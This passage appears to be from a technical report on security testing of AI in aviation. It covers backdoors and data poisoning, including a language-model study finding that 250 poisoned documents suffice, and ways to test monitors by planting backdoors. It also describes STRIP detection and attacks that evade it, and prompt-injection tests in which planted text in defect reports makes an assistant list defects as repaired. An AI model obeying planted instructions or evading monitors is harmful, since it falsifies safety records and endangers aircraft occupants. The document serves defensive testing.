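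Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. This held even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training given to commercial models.

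The figure of 250 may not apply to an aviation vision model. The researchers' trigger was always the same string of characters, whereas a tarpaulin's apparent size, shape and brightness change as an aircraft approaches. Their poisoned models also only had to produce gibberish, while a useful false offset has to stay steady from one image to the next. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. These differences suggest that an attacker would need more than 250 images, but other differences could reduce the number. For example, a landing-aid network may process each training image dozens of times, and so have more chances to learn the trigger.

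The study is still a good reason to distrust small spot checks. Suppose a training set contains 250 poisoned images and an inspector looks at 1,000 chosen at random. If the set has 100,000 images, the inspector has a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image. If it has 10 million, the chance is about 2.5%. The inspector also has to recognise the image as poisoned.

### Planting a known backdoor

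In seeded testing, testers plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and test whether the monitors catch it. The National Academies recommend this for monitors that watch a model during use, and it can also test a developer's pre-release checks.

For the landing aid, the testers copy the training set, add tarpaulin images with false corners and train a separate network on the altered copy. They might repeat this with 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 poisoned images, which would also give the developer its own estimate of how many an attacker needs.

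The testers first confirm that the backdoor works, using three measurements like those of Souly and colleagues. They count how often the trigger causes the false offset, how often the network behaves normally without it, and how often the network behaves normally when shown something similar to the trigger, such as an orange vehicle. If the trigger works only one time in ten, a monitor that raises no alarm may have had nothing to detect.

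Next, the people who run the monitors receive seeded and clean networks without knowing which is which. The clean networks are needed to measure false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every network would catch every backdoor. A monitor that flags 18 of 20 seeded networks and 6 of 20 clean ones catches 90% of the backdoors but also wrongly rejects 30% of the clean networks. Even if a monitor flags all 20 seeded networks, its true detection rate could be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

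The size of the planted error can determine whether a backdoor is caught. The aid's check against satellite position has a 15-metre limit, so it would easily catch a backdoor that adds 20 metres but would normally miss one that adds 10. A developer who planted only the larger error would make the check look more effective than it is, so the test should include several sizes above and below the limit.

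Testers can only plant backdoors they have thought of. The National Academies found that defences designed for known attacks are not effective against novel ones. A separate team can make the test harder by inventing triggers and keeping some of them secret from the monitor's developers. A mix-up could put a network with a planted backdoor on an aircraft, so the team should delete these networks after the test and, until then, keep them away from the computers that sign release files.

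### STRIP

EASA's 2024 guidance gives STRIP as an example of a method developers could use to check for poisoning before a model enters service. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) designed STRIP to check each image while the model is in use. The method blends the image with several clean ones and runs the network on each blend. An ordinary image should give uncertain or changing predictions, because the blends hide part of its content. A strong trigger can dominate every blend, so the prediction barely varies.

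STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when a network spreads its confidence over several answers and low when it is sure of one. If the network gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the possible answers, the entropy of one blend is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The method averages H over all the blends and flags the image if the average is below a threshold. For example, a damage detector might sort photographs of aircraft panels into sound, corroded and cracked. The invented figures below are its probabilities for those classes, in that order.

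| Overlaid panel | Ordinary photograph | Entropy | Photograph with trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Corroded | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Corroded | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cracked | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 1.25 | | 0.16 |

Testers can set the threshold using only clean photographs, without seeing the trigger. If the entropy of clean photographs follows a bell curve with an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, flagging anything below 0.5 gives about 1% false alarms. This threshold flags the photograph with the trigger and passes the ordinary one.

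The formula measures the uncertainty of each prediction, which differs slightly from how much the predictions vary across blends. If the network gave one blend a 100% probability of being sound and the next a 100% probability of being cracked, both entropies would be zero, and STRIP would flag the photograph even though the prediction had changed. Testers should therefore record the predictions too. They also need overlays from every category, because blending one sound panel with another may produce a confident "sound" prediction without any trigger.

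Gao and colleagues first tried STRIP on handwritten digits. They added a small square to 600 of 50,000 training images and relabelled them all as the digit 7. The resulting network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, slightly more than an unpoisoned network (98.62%), so an accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning. It classified 99.86% of images with the square as 7. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the images with the square. It missed none in four other tests, one of them on traffic signs.

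Those images were at most 32 pixels across. On the traffic signs, ten blends added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took less than 5. The landing aid has only 33 milliseconds for each image. If its network took 10 milliseconds per prediction, ten blends in sequence would take 100 milliseconds, so STRIP would fit better into testing before release.

STRIP also misses triggers that work only on certain categories. In one experiment, the researchers built a trigger that made the model classify seven kinds of object as horses 98.2% of the time but usually failed on ships and trucks. They acknowledged that STRIP is not effective against such triggers. An attacker who only wants cracked panels to pass inspection would have good reason to use one.

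The team also tried an adaptive attack, training a network to give random answers when the trigger appeared in a blended image. The entropy of triggered images then looked like that of clean ones, and the attack still worked 99.95% of the time. It was still detectable because even clean images had an entropy above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten categories. A more careful attacker might avoid this side effect. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) later reported that STRIP flagged none of 20 images containing its trigger.

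The landing aid poses a more basic problem because its network outputs corner positions instead of category probabilities. Testers could measure how far the corners move between blends, which might expose a trigger that always produces the same corners. But if the trigger adds 10 metres to the correct offset, the corners still follow the runway and move by a normal amount. STRIP therefore suits the damage detector better than the landing aid.

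### Instructions hidden in aviation text

The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that prompt injection works because current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. An assistant summarising a document may therefore follow an instruction written in it. The review treats this weakness as an architectural problem that developers cannot fix by writing better standing instructions.

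Pilots can already use AI tools to prepare for flights. In iPad Pilot News' *Can AI Brief Your Next Flight?*, the reviewer tried one called PilotGPT, which checked the weather and recommended against making the flight later in the day. *NOTAM-Evolve* (2025) presents a language-model system for interpreting official notices to pilots, which warn of hazards such as closed runways.

An attacker hiding an instruction in a pilot notice would normally have to get it past the organisation that issues the notices. Maintenance records are easier to reach, because many mechanics and contractors can type free text into them. A report of a hydraulic leak could include an instruction for the assistant to list the defect as repaired. To send datalink text, an attacker needs a radio but no login, because the existing links do not authenticate the sender.

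A false report and a planted instruction need separate tests. A false notice of a runway closure can mislead a human reader as easily as an assistant. A planted instruction might make the assistant leave a different, genuine notice out of its summary. A pilot would probably find the instruction odd if they read the original notices, but might never see it if they read only the summary.

### A test with harmless markers

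For example, testers might examine an airline assistant that reads defect reports, looks up parts and drafts work orders. They could connect it to dummy tools that record each request without acting on it. They would then take 200 old reports and add a harmless instruction to a copy of each, such as to include the word "marigold" or request a part that does not exist. Finally, they would ask the assistant the same question about the original and the altered copy and compare the results.

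*CounterSteer* (2026) usefully sorts results into three categories: calls to a tool the attacker chose, false values in a legitimate call, and planted text that leaks into a call the attacker did not target. It counts only the first two as successful attacks. An aviation test also needs a category for altered advice, because an assistant with no tools can still mislead someone.

| Result | Example | Count as a successful attack? |
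|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised tool call | The assistant orders a part that nobody requested | Yes |
| Altered value | It drafts the right work order for the wrong aircraft | Yes, if the instruction asked for this |
| Altered advice | It describes an open defect as repaired | Yes, if the instruction asked for this |
| Leaked text | "Marigold" appears in a parts search that the instruction did not target | Record separately |

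Testers use the unchanged reports to measure how often the assistant makes the same mistake without an attack, so that they don't blame every such mistake on the attack. In *LongPIBench* (2026), one small model produced the attacker's desired result in 2% of email summaries when there was no planted text, and in 79% when the planted text was written as if it came from someone in authority.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also measures whether the assistant still completes the user's task under attack. An assistant that refuses to read any suspicious report would resist most attacks, but mechanics would soon stop using it. The paper also measures whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

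Harmless markers can give a misleading success rate, because a model may add the word "marigold" to a summary but refuse to change a bolt's tightening torque. Testers can follow up with realistic instructions about a fictional aircraft, still using dummy tools.

### Results so far

There seems to be no published test of planted instructions in an aviation assistant. The available benchmarks measure other things. MITRE (2025) and the FAA introduced one for aerospace language tasks, and *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) covers emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. In *α³-Bench* (2026), several models achieved a perfect success rate on simulated drone missions, but a model can do that and still obey a planted instruction.

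*NRT-Bench* (2026) comes closer by putting a team of five language-model operators in charge of a simulated nuclear power station while attackers send them messages through four channels over several turns. An aviation version could use a simulated airline control centre, where a false maintenance entry might make a later datalink message more believable.

For now, the most relevant figures come from industrial documents. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%) across several models and tasks. The rate was 64.0% for predictive maintenance, which estimates when equipment will need repair, and 97% for attacks that tried to falsify the result of that task. An airline's assistant might use a stronger model or different safeguards, so these figures justify testing it but do not predict its failure rate.

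Safeguards can reduce the risk considerably. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), 73.2% of attacks succeeded against undefended models. Filtering suspicious content cut this to 41.0%, adding stricter separation between instructions and data cut it to 23.4%, and the complete set of defences cut it to 8.7%. Most of the attacks that still worked were sophisticated ones, which a determined attacker would be more likely to use.

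A developer can get a firmer guarantee by limiting what the assistant can do. If it has no tool for sending work orders, planted text cannot make it send one. However, this makes the assistant less useful and does not prevent altered advice, so testers also need to find out whether people notice when advice has been altered. In 2023 the National Academies found that how attacks affect people working with AI was not well understood. Testers could give mechanics a mixture of sound and altered summaries, with the original reports one click away, and count how many mechanics open the originals before signing off the aircraft.

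## How can a search find rare failures in flight simulation?

An error in an AI component harms an aircraft only if it lasts long enough, comes at a bad moment and gets past everyone who could correct it. For example, a mechanic who opens the original defect report can catch an altered summary, and pilots can often catch a bad reading from the landing aid. Testers therefore run the component in a closed loop, where its outputs affect the simulated or real aircraft and so change its next inputs, and search for chains of events that end in harm.

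### Why single errors and random runs are not enough

If the landing aid processed 30 images a second and showed a false offset of 6 metres for one image, the error would disappear before either pilot could react. A false offset of 2 metres that lasted half a minute would lead the pilots to steer the aircraft 2 metres off the centreline. If the 2-metre error changed sides each time they corrected it, they might swing from side to side. A test on separate images would rank the 6-metre error as the worst of the three, although it does the least harm.

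*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) argues that testing robustness around individual images can show that a network is sensitive to small changes, but not how much change the aircraft can safely tolerate.

The obvious closed-loop test is Monte Carlo simulation, which picks the wind, sensor errors and pilots' actions at random and counts the failures. It works well for estimating how common failures are, but it finds them slowly in a safe system. If one approach in ten million ends in harm, a tester needs about 30 million simulated approaches for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. At 1.2 seconds each, one computer would need more than a year to run them.

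### How adaptive stress testing works

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a faster method that some of them had introduced at a conference in 2015. Adaptive stress testing uses search or reinforcement learning in simulation to find the most likely path to a failure. It treats the test as a series of decisions by an opponent who controls the surroundings:

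- The state is everything the simulator needs to continue, such as the aircraft's positions and speeds.
- An action is the disturbance in the next time step, such as a gust, a sensor error or a pilot's turn.
- The failure is an event that the testers define in advance. For collision avoidance it is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
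- The reward tells the opponent how well it is doing.

The reward R depends on the state s and the disturbance x:

- R = R_E if the run ends in a failure, where R_E is zero or a positive bonus
- R = −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance by which it missed
- R = log p(x | s) at every other step, where p is the natural probability of that disturbance

The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the steps' log probabilities. An opponent rewarded with the log probability of each step therefore finds the most likely failure when it earns the highest possible total, provided the penalty for ending without a failure is large enough.

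The miss distance d measures how close a run came to a failure, which helps guide the search. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a version for collision avoidance that leaves out d and gives an infinite penalty to every run without a near collision. All these runs then score the same, so the search has no guidance until it happens to find a failure.

Lee and colleagues could not see inside the system they tested, because the FAA supplied it as a compiled program. They therefore let the search choose random seeds, which determine the numbers a simulator's random-number generator produces. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying them.

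They chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far. Each round has four stages:

1. Start at the beginning and follow the most promising branches.
2. Add a new branch.
3. Finish the run with random disturbances.
4. Use the total reward to update the value of every branch on the path.

The most promising branch is the one with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the branch's average reward so far, N is how often the search has reached this point, n is how often it has taken this branch, and c sets how much it explores. The second term is large for branches the search has rarely taken, so one run with a low reward does not rule them out. The search also limits how fast it adds branches. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, a point visited 100 times has about 25 branches.

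Deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, replaces the tree with a neural network that estimates the value of each disturbance in each state. The network generalizes to similar states, so it can attack from starting positions it has never tried, but it needs a longer training run.

### An encounter between two aircraft

Suppose aircraft A is flying level. Aircraft B is coming the other way, 500 feet higher, and will pass directly overhead in 40 seconds. The simulation has four 10-second steps. In each step, B holds its height with probability 0.90, descends 150 feet with probability 0.08, or descends 300 feet with probability 0.02.

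A collision avoidance system on A checks the gap at the start of each step. If B is less than 300 feet above A, the system signals A's pilots to descend, and A descends 200 feet in that step and in each later one. The run ends in failure if the aircraft pass less than 100 feet apart. The table shows five of the 81 possible paths, using the gap in feet as the miss distance and adding no bonus for a failure.

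| B's descent in each step (feet) | Alert | Gap when passing (feet) | Sum of log-probabilities | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | None | 500 | −0.4 | −500.4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 300 | None | 200 | −4.2 | −204.2 |
| 0, 0, 300, 150 | Step 4 | 250 | −6.6 | −256.6 |
| 0, 0, 150, 300 | None | 50 | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| 0, 150, 300, 300 | Step 4 | 50 | −10.5 | −10.5 |

A steep descent in the last step scores −204.2 instead of −500.4, so the search returns to it and varies the earlier steps. Adding a gentle descent in the step before causes a failure. The same two descents in the opposite order are equally likely but harmless, because the steep one triggers an alert while there is still time to act. The path with two steep descents also ends in failure, but it scores lower because it is 45 times less likely.

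Random simulation would find a failure in this small example about once in 250 runs. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 50 steps, which would give about 7 × 10²³ paths even with only three choices at each step.

### Collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was still developing it. Two aircraft with the same system started from positions based on US radar data. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no alert to obey. The pilots obeyed every alert perfectly, with a delay of five seconds for the first alert and three seconds for any later one.

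The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18 in 100 is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a conflict and the search then looked for the worst outcome from each.

In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded to an instruction to climb. The instruction had made sense when the system gave it, but the pilots were now below the other aircraft and climbing towards it.

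With three aircraft, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way, because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Its developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. This is good evidence for the method, because the search found a real weakness without any information about the system's design.

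The researchers also ran ACAS X and the older TCAS side by side with the same seeds, and rewarded the search when one failed and the other did not. They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each. In 28 of these 27,000 paths, only ACAS X failed. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 paths in which only TCAS failed. In one of the 28, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet a second. TCAS alerted both crews early enough, but ACAS X waited longer, as it often does to avoid unnecessary alerts.

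ACAS X did better than TCAS on these counts and in much larger random simulations, where its risk of a near collision was 17% to 54% lower. The counts of 28 and 39 are too small, and depend too much on the search, to measure the difference. The side-by-side method is more useful for finding what a new version has made worse. The landing aid's developer could use it after retraining to look for approaches on which only the new network misleads the pilots.

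### Flight plans

Flight management systems turn a list of waypoints into a path the autopilot can follow. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested the part that calculates this path in a commercial system still under development. Their search chose up to 12 waypoints and the winds between San Francisco and Los Angeles. A run failed if the predicted length of a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from its radius and angle.

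Each method had 5,000 runs.

| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |
| Cross-entropy method, which shifts its random choices towards failures | 24 | Run 249 |
| Random simulation | 5 | Run 128 |
| Random routes from a navigation database | 0 | None |

Many of the 4,394 failures are near-duplicates, because once the search finds a failure, it tries small variations to make that failure more likely. Many came from placing the same waypoint twice in a row. In a more interesting case, two waypoints about 490 feet apart made the predicted turn run 3 nautical miles too far.

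None of the published routes sampled from the database caused a failure, which suggests that the fault would rarely matter on ordinary flights. Moss and colleagues did not fly the faulty paths. They note that finding out what the aircraft would do would require running each path through a complete simulated flight management system.

### Taxiing by camera

TaxiNet is a Boeing neural network that uses a camera on the wing to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Julian and colleagues built a similar system for a Cessna 208B in the X-Plane flight simulator. The system took one picture a second, shrank it to 8 by 16 grey pixels and steered the aircraft as it taxied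 at 5 metres a second.

In 400 ordinary runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The researchers then let a search alter the pictures. Each second, the search chose only how far the pixels could change and which way to push the steering. Marabou, a program that can prove facts about neural networks, computed the most harmful picture within that limit. A run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline.

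| Largest change to a pixel (share of full brightness) | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | No failure found | – |
| 2.8% | 26 | −125.8 |
| 3.5% | 21 | −147.9 |
| 4.0% | 11 | −98.1 |

At 4%, constantly pushing the aircraft left was enough to force it off the taxiway. This failed at 3.5%, so the search first turned the aircraft right and then swung it hard to the left. When the researchers replaced Marabou's pictures with the most harmful of 5,000 random ones each second, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres.

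The attack worked because the altered pictures darkened the lines at the taxiway's edge and the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between the painted dashes. In repeat runs from other starting points, the aircraft left the taxiway only if it crossed in such a gap. A developer can use this finding, for example by adding training images from the gaps.

Tree search took between one and six hours, and deep Q-learning took 24 to 36. Deep Q-learning found less likely failures than tree search when it had two disturbances to choose from, but more likely ones when it had six.

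### Searches for other kinds of fault

Some searches don't need probabilities. In *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues (2024) trained a program to choose flight actions, such as take-off and landing, that would make a drone break as many written rules as possible. The program caused deviations from expected behaviour in ArduCopter, a widely used open-source autopilot, and found four types of fault in the displays of an industrial ground station.

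Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022), in *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, looked for outputs that contradict physics. An engineer might know that raising one input and lowering another must increase the output. They searched near real measurements for inputs that made a neural network break such a rule. On two industrial models of aircraft performance, a search method that imitates a flock of birds found far more violations than random sampling or a genetic algorithm. This kind of test would suit the landing aid, whose distance estimate should always fall as the runway grows wider in the image.

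More recent work has extended these methods. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) uses language models to write drone test scenarios and analyse the results. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to ships.

### When the disturbance is an attacker

Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by their natural probability, but an attacker's choices have no natural probability. For anything the attacker controls, testers should instead set limits on the attacker's access and effort, then search within those limits for the attack that makes a failure most likely. Wind and the behavior of uninvolved pilots keep their natural probabilities because the attacker cannot choose them.

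In the encounter between aircraft A and B, suppose an attacker can make B appear 150 feet higher than it is, without touching either aircraft's controls. The collision avoidance system then alerts too late or not at all. Three gentle descents in a row, which were harmless before, now end in a near collision, and the overall chance of failure rises from 0.4% to 0.9%.

In the taxiing results, the 4% change has a higher log-likelihood than the 2.8% change because it needs only 11 steps. But the log-likelihoods rest on the researchers' assumption that small changes to a picture are more common than large ones, not on measurements at an airport. A security team would care more about the 2.8% change, the smallest that caused a failure.

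The search also has to be limited to changes the attacker could make. To simulate someone who paints a pattern on the taxiway, it should choose the pattern before the run and keep it fixed as the aircraft moves.

Random seeds represent an attacker poorly because they can only produce events the simulator already includes. If its traffic model has no false aircraft, no seed will create one, so the tester has to add the attack explicitly, with settings such as the transmitter's position, the start time and the false altitude.

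A security team may also need to reexamine failures that a safety team has dismissed as too rare. Two waypoints 490 feet apart are unlikely in an ordinary flight plan, but anyone able to edit the plan could put them there.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

A search can find failures that depend on mistakes in the simulator. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred only when a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these even rarer than their model suggested, because the simulator left out an earlier traffic warning that real crews receive. In another case, they could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

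Testers can expose false failures like these by replaying them in a better simulator or on a test bench. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends that spacecraft testers start with methods such as adaptive stress testing, while each simulation takes little compute, and then move to more realistic models. However, Sartaj and colleagues warn that scenarios written for a software simulation may not be useful once real hardware or a real flight replaces part of that simulation.

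Failures that the simulator cannot produce are a bigger problem, because there is nothing to replay. The language-model agents in the 2025 drone study proposed a river rescue, but common drone simulators could not show how a drowning person moves. Similarly, if the landing aid's simulator does not draw glare on a wet runway, no search will find the errors that glare causes.

Testers can check for some of these gaps by running the network on real and simulated images of the same scene. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this for taxiing by comparing a network's position estimates from generated images with its estimates from held-out images. If the landing aid's typical error is 2 metres on real approaches but only half a metre in the simulator, the simulated images are probably too easy.

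### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can rule out failures that a search might miss, but only within set limits. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to give its turn advice, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that could prove facts about them.

Each network has 300 artificial neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the set of neurons passing on a number were known, the whole network would reduce to simple linear equations. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets, so Reluplex puts off deciding what each neuron does for as long as it can, and splits the problem in two only when it has to.

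A property gives a range for each of the five inputs and states what the network may advise within those ranges. It might cover every encounter with a distant, slower aircraft. A successful proof holds for every combination of inputs in those ranges, including ones that no tester would think to try. According to Gariel and colleagues, Reluplex proved, among other things, that the network gives the same output throughout certain regions of inputs.

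The original study had ten properties. Later work by the same researchers checked four of them on all 45 networks. The other six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished.

These proofs cover single pieces of advice and don't show whether two aircraft stay apart after a series of them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* cites a 2022 conference paper whose title describes a neural-network version of an early ACAS Xu prototype as unsafe in closed-loop verification. The proofs also assume that the inputs are true, so they offer no protection against a fake aircraft in the input data.

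Verification programs have become much faster. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu check. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems across the main benchmarks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. One benchmark, from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, covers networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. It includes checks on whether the prediction stays stable when sensor readings change by 5% to 40%.

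Camera images are still difficult. The organisers reported that α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks of image classifiers, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The images were at most 64 pixels across, and each check covered only small changes to one image.

Verification programs can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Developers should therefore confirm a proof with a second program before relying on it. The competition's organisers want every program to eventually produce a proof that others can check.

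Some researchers have tried to prove that a camera-guided aircraft is safe in a closed loop. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) tried to show that a taxiing aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre. It replaced the camera with a second neural network that draws the runway from any position, so that it could analyse both networks together. Such a proof covers only images that the second network can draw. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) simplified the problem by sorting TaxiNet's estimates into five bands of position and three of heading. It counted an aircraft as off course only beyond 8 metres or 35 degrees, a far looser limit than Boeing's 1.5 metres.

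The landing aid's developer could use a proof to check the program that turns runway corners into a distance. The program is only a few lines long, so the proof could cover every set of corners and every runway width in the database. The developer would still have to search for failures in the network and in the pilots' reactions to it.

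## What makes a test meaningful?

When a search of the landing aid finds no failures, the search may have been too weak. A test is meaningful if its design makes that explanation unlikely. Testers can try the wrong attacks, test a version that will never fly, measure the wrong thing or stop as soon as the results look good. The criteria for a meaningful test follow from these mistakes.

### A stated threat model

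A claim that an AI component "resisted all attacks" means little unless the testers state what the attacker could do. If a camera-based landing aid passes a test that allows only faint changes to each pixel, the result does not cover a tarpaulin beside the runway, which alters far fewer pixels but may turn them from black to white. An airline that reads only "resisted all attacks" could easily assume that the result covers the tarpaulin too.

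### An attacker who knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. In 2017, almost nobody who proposed a defence for an image classifier tested it this way. The share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. They stayed within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker, and still cut the accuracy of all 13 well below the published figures.

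One defence kept only the largest tenth of the values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the gradient doesn't predict the effect of a larger change. The designers reported 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, which showed that the defence had made the network's errors harder to find without making them less common.

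Another defence added noise to each image and raised an alarm if the network's scores changed too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. The new attack searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image and stayed steady when noise was added. The detector flagged none of these altered images, although it did flag some ordinary ones.

Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused one that had beaten an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one has to be fitted to its defence. A developer can therefore start with a standard attack program, but should then adapt the attack to the defence being tested.

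These older results concern image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models, where stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules).

For the landing aid, an adaptive tester would use knowledge of the satellite comparison and the runway-shape check to search for a false offset that passes both. A real attacker may not know about these checks when the aid enters service, but could later learn about them by studying a second-hand unit. Testers can also run the search without inside knowledge and compare the two results to measure how far the aid depends on secrecy.

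### A weakness that the test must find

Testers can check their own attack by removing the limit on how much it may change each image. Without that limit, an attacker can replace the image with one from a different landing approach, so the attack should always succeed, and if it doesn't, it is faulty.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a stricter check. It borrows the idea of seeded testing, but the planted weakness tests the attack instead of a monitor:

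1. Take a test image and the network under test, and remove the network's last layer.
2. Make many altered copies of the image. Some have changes well within the attacker's limit and others have changes exactly at the limit.
3. Train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart without a single mistake.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network. Every copy at the limit now counts as a successful attack, so the attack has something to find.
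5. Try about as many random changes, to see how easy the weakness is to find by luck.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences, requiring the attack to find the planted weakness at least 95% of the time. The designers' original attacks failed it for 11 of the 13 defences. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11, and the researchers broke the other two.

One of the two defences included a detector that its designers did not account for in their own test attack. A better attack cut the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%. To catch this mistake, the researchers ran a second version of the check in which the attack had to trigger the detector. An attack designed without regard to the detector may pass one version but is unlikely to pass both.

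The check can miss flaws, as it did in two evaluations. In one, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random changes succeeded more than three-quarters of the time. In the other, the attack pushed the network away from its own answer instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected a mistake. The landing aid's testers could make the same error. If the network places the runway 5 metres too far left, an attack that pushes its estimate away from that position may move the estimate closer to the correct one.

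Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with a weakness that is very hard to find and making it easier to find until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random changes do about as well at that point, the attack is poor. They designed their check for classifiers and expect others to adapt it. For the landing aid, testers could retrain the last layer so that a faint pattern beside the runway moves the corners by 10 pixels, then check whether their search finds a pattern with that effect.

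### The configuration that will fly

The other newly broken defence had a different fault. Some layers of its network adjust to the images they receive during training, and developers normally freeze these layers before use. The designers left them unfrozen, so the network kept changing while they attacked it, and their attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the layers and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the weakness every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

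Smaller differences can also mislead. Suppose the landing aid blanks its display when the network's confidence drops below 80%, but the testers use a development version with a threshold of 50%. They will see false offsets that no pilot would see, and miss many cases in which the production unit would blank its display. As with fuzzing, testers can search on a development copy if they reproduce the findings on a production unit. They should also run at least one black-box search on the production unit, in case it has weaknesses that the copy lacks.

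### Effects on the aircraft

Accuracy is a poor measure of danger because it doesn't show when errors occur. Suppose two versions of the landing aid each give a wrong position for 5% of images. On a two-minute approach at 30 images a second, that is 180 images out of 3,600. In one version the errors are scattered, and a simple average over time removes most of the error. In the other, all 180 come in a row just before touchdown, and the pilots see false guidance for six seconds.

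Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out a two-year research project for EASA called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). In the summary of the MLEAP final report, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) warn that common measures such as precision and recall cover only the technical performance of the AI component. They ask what 95% accuracy means for the whole system, and how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed.

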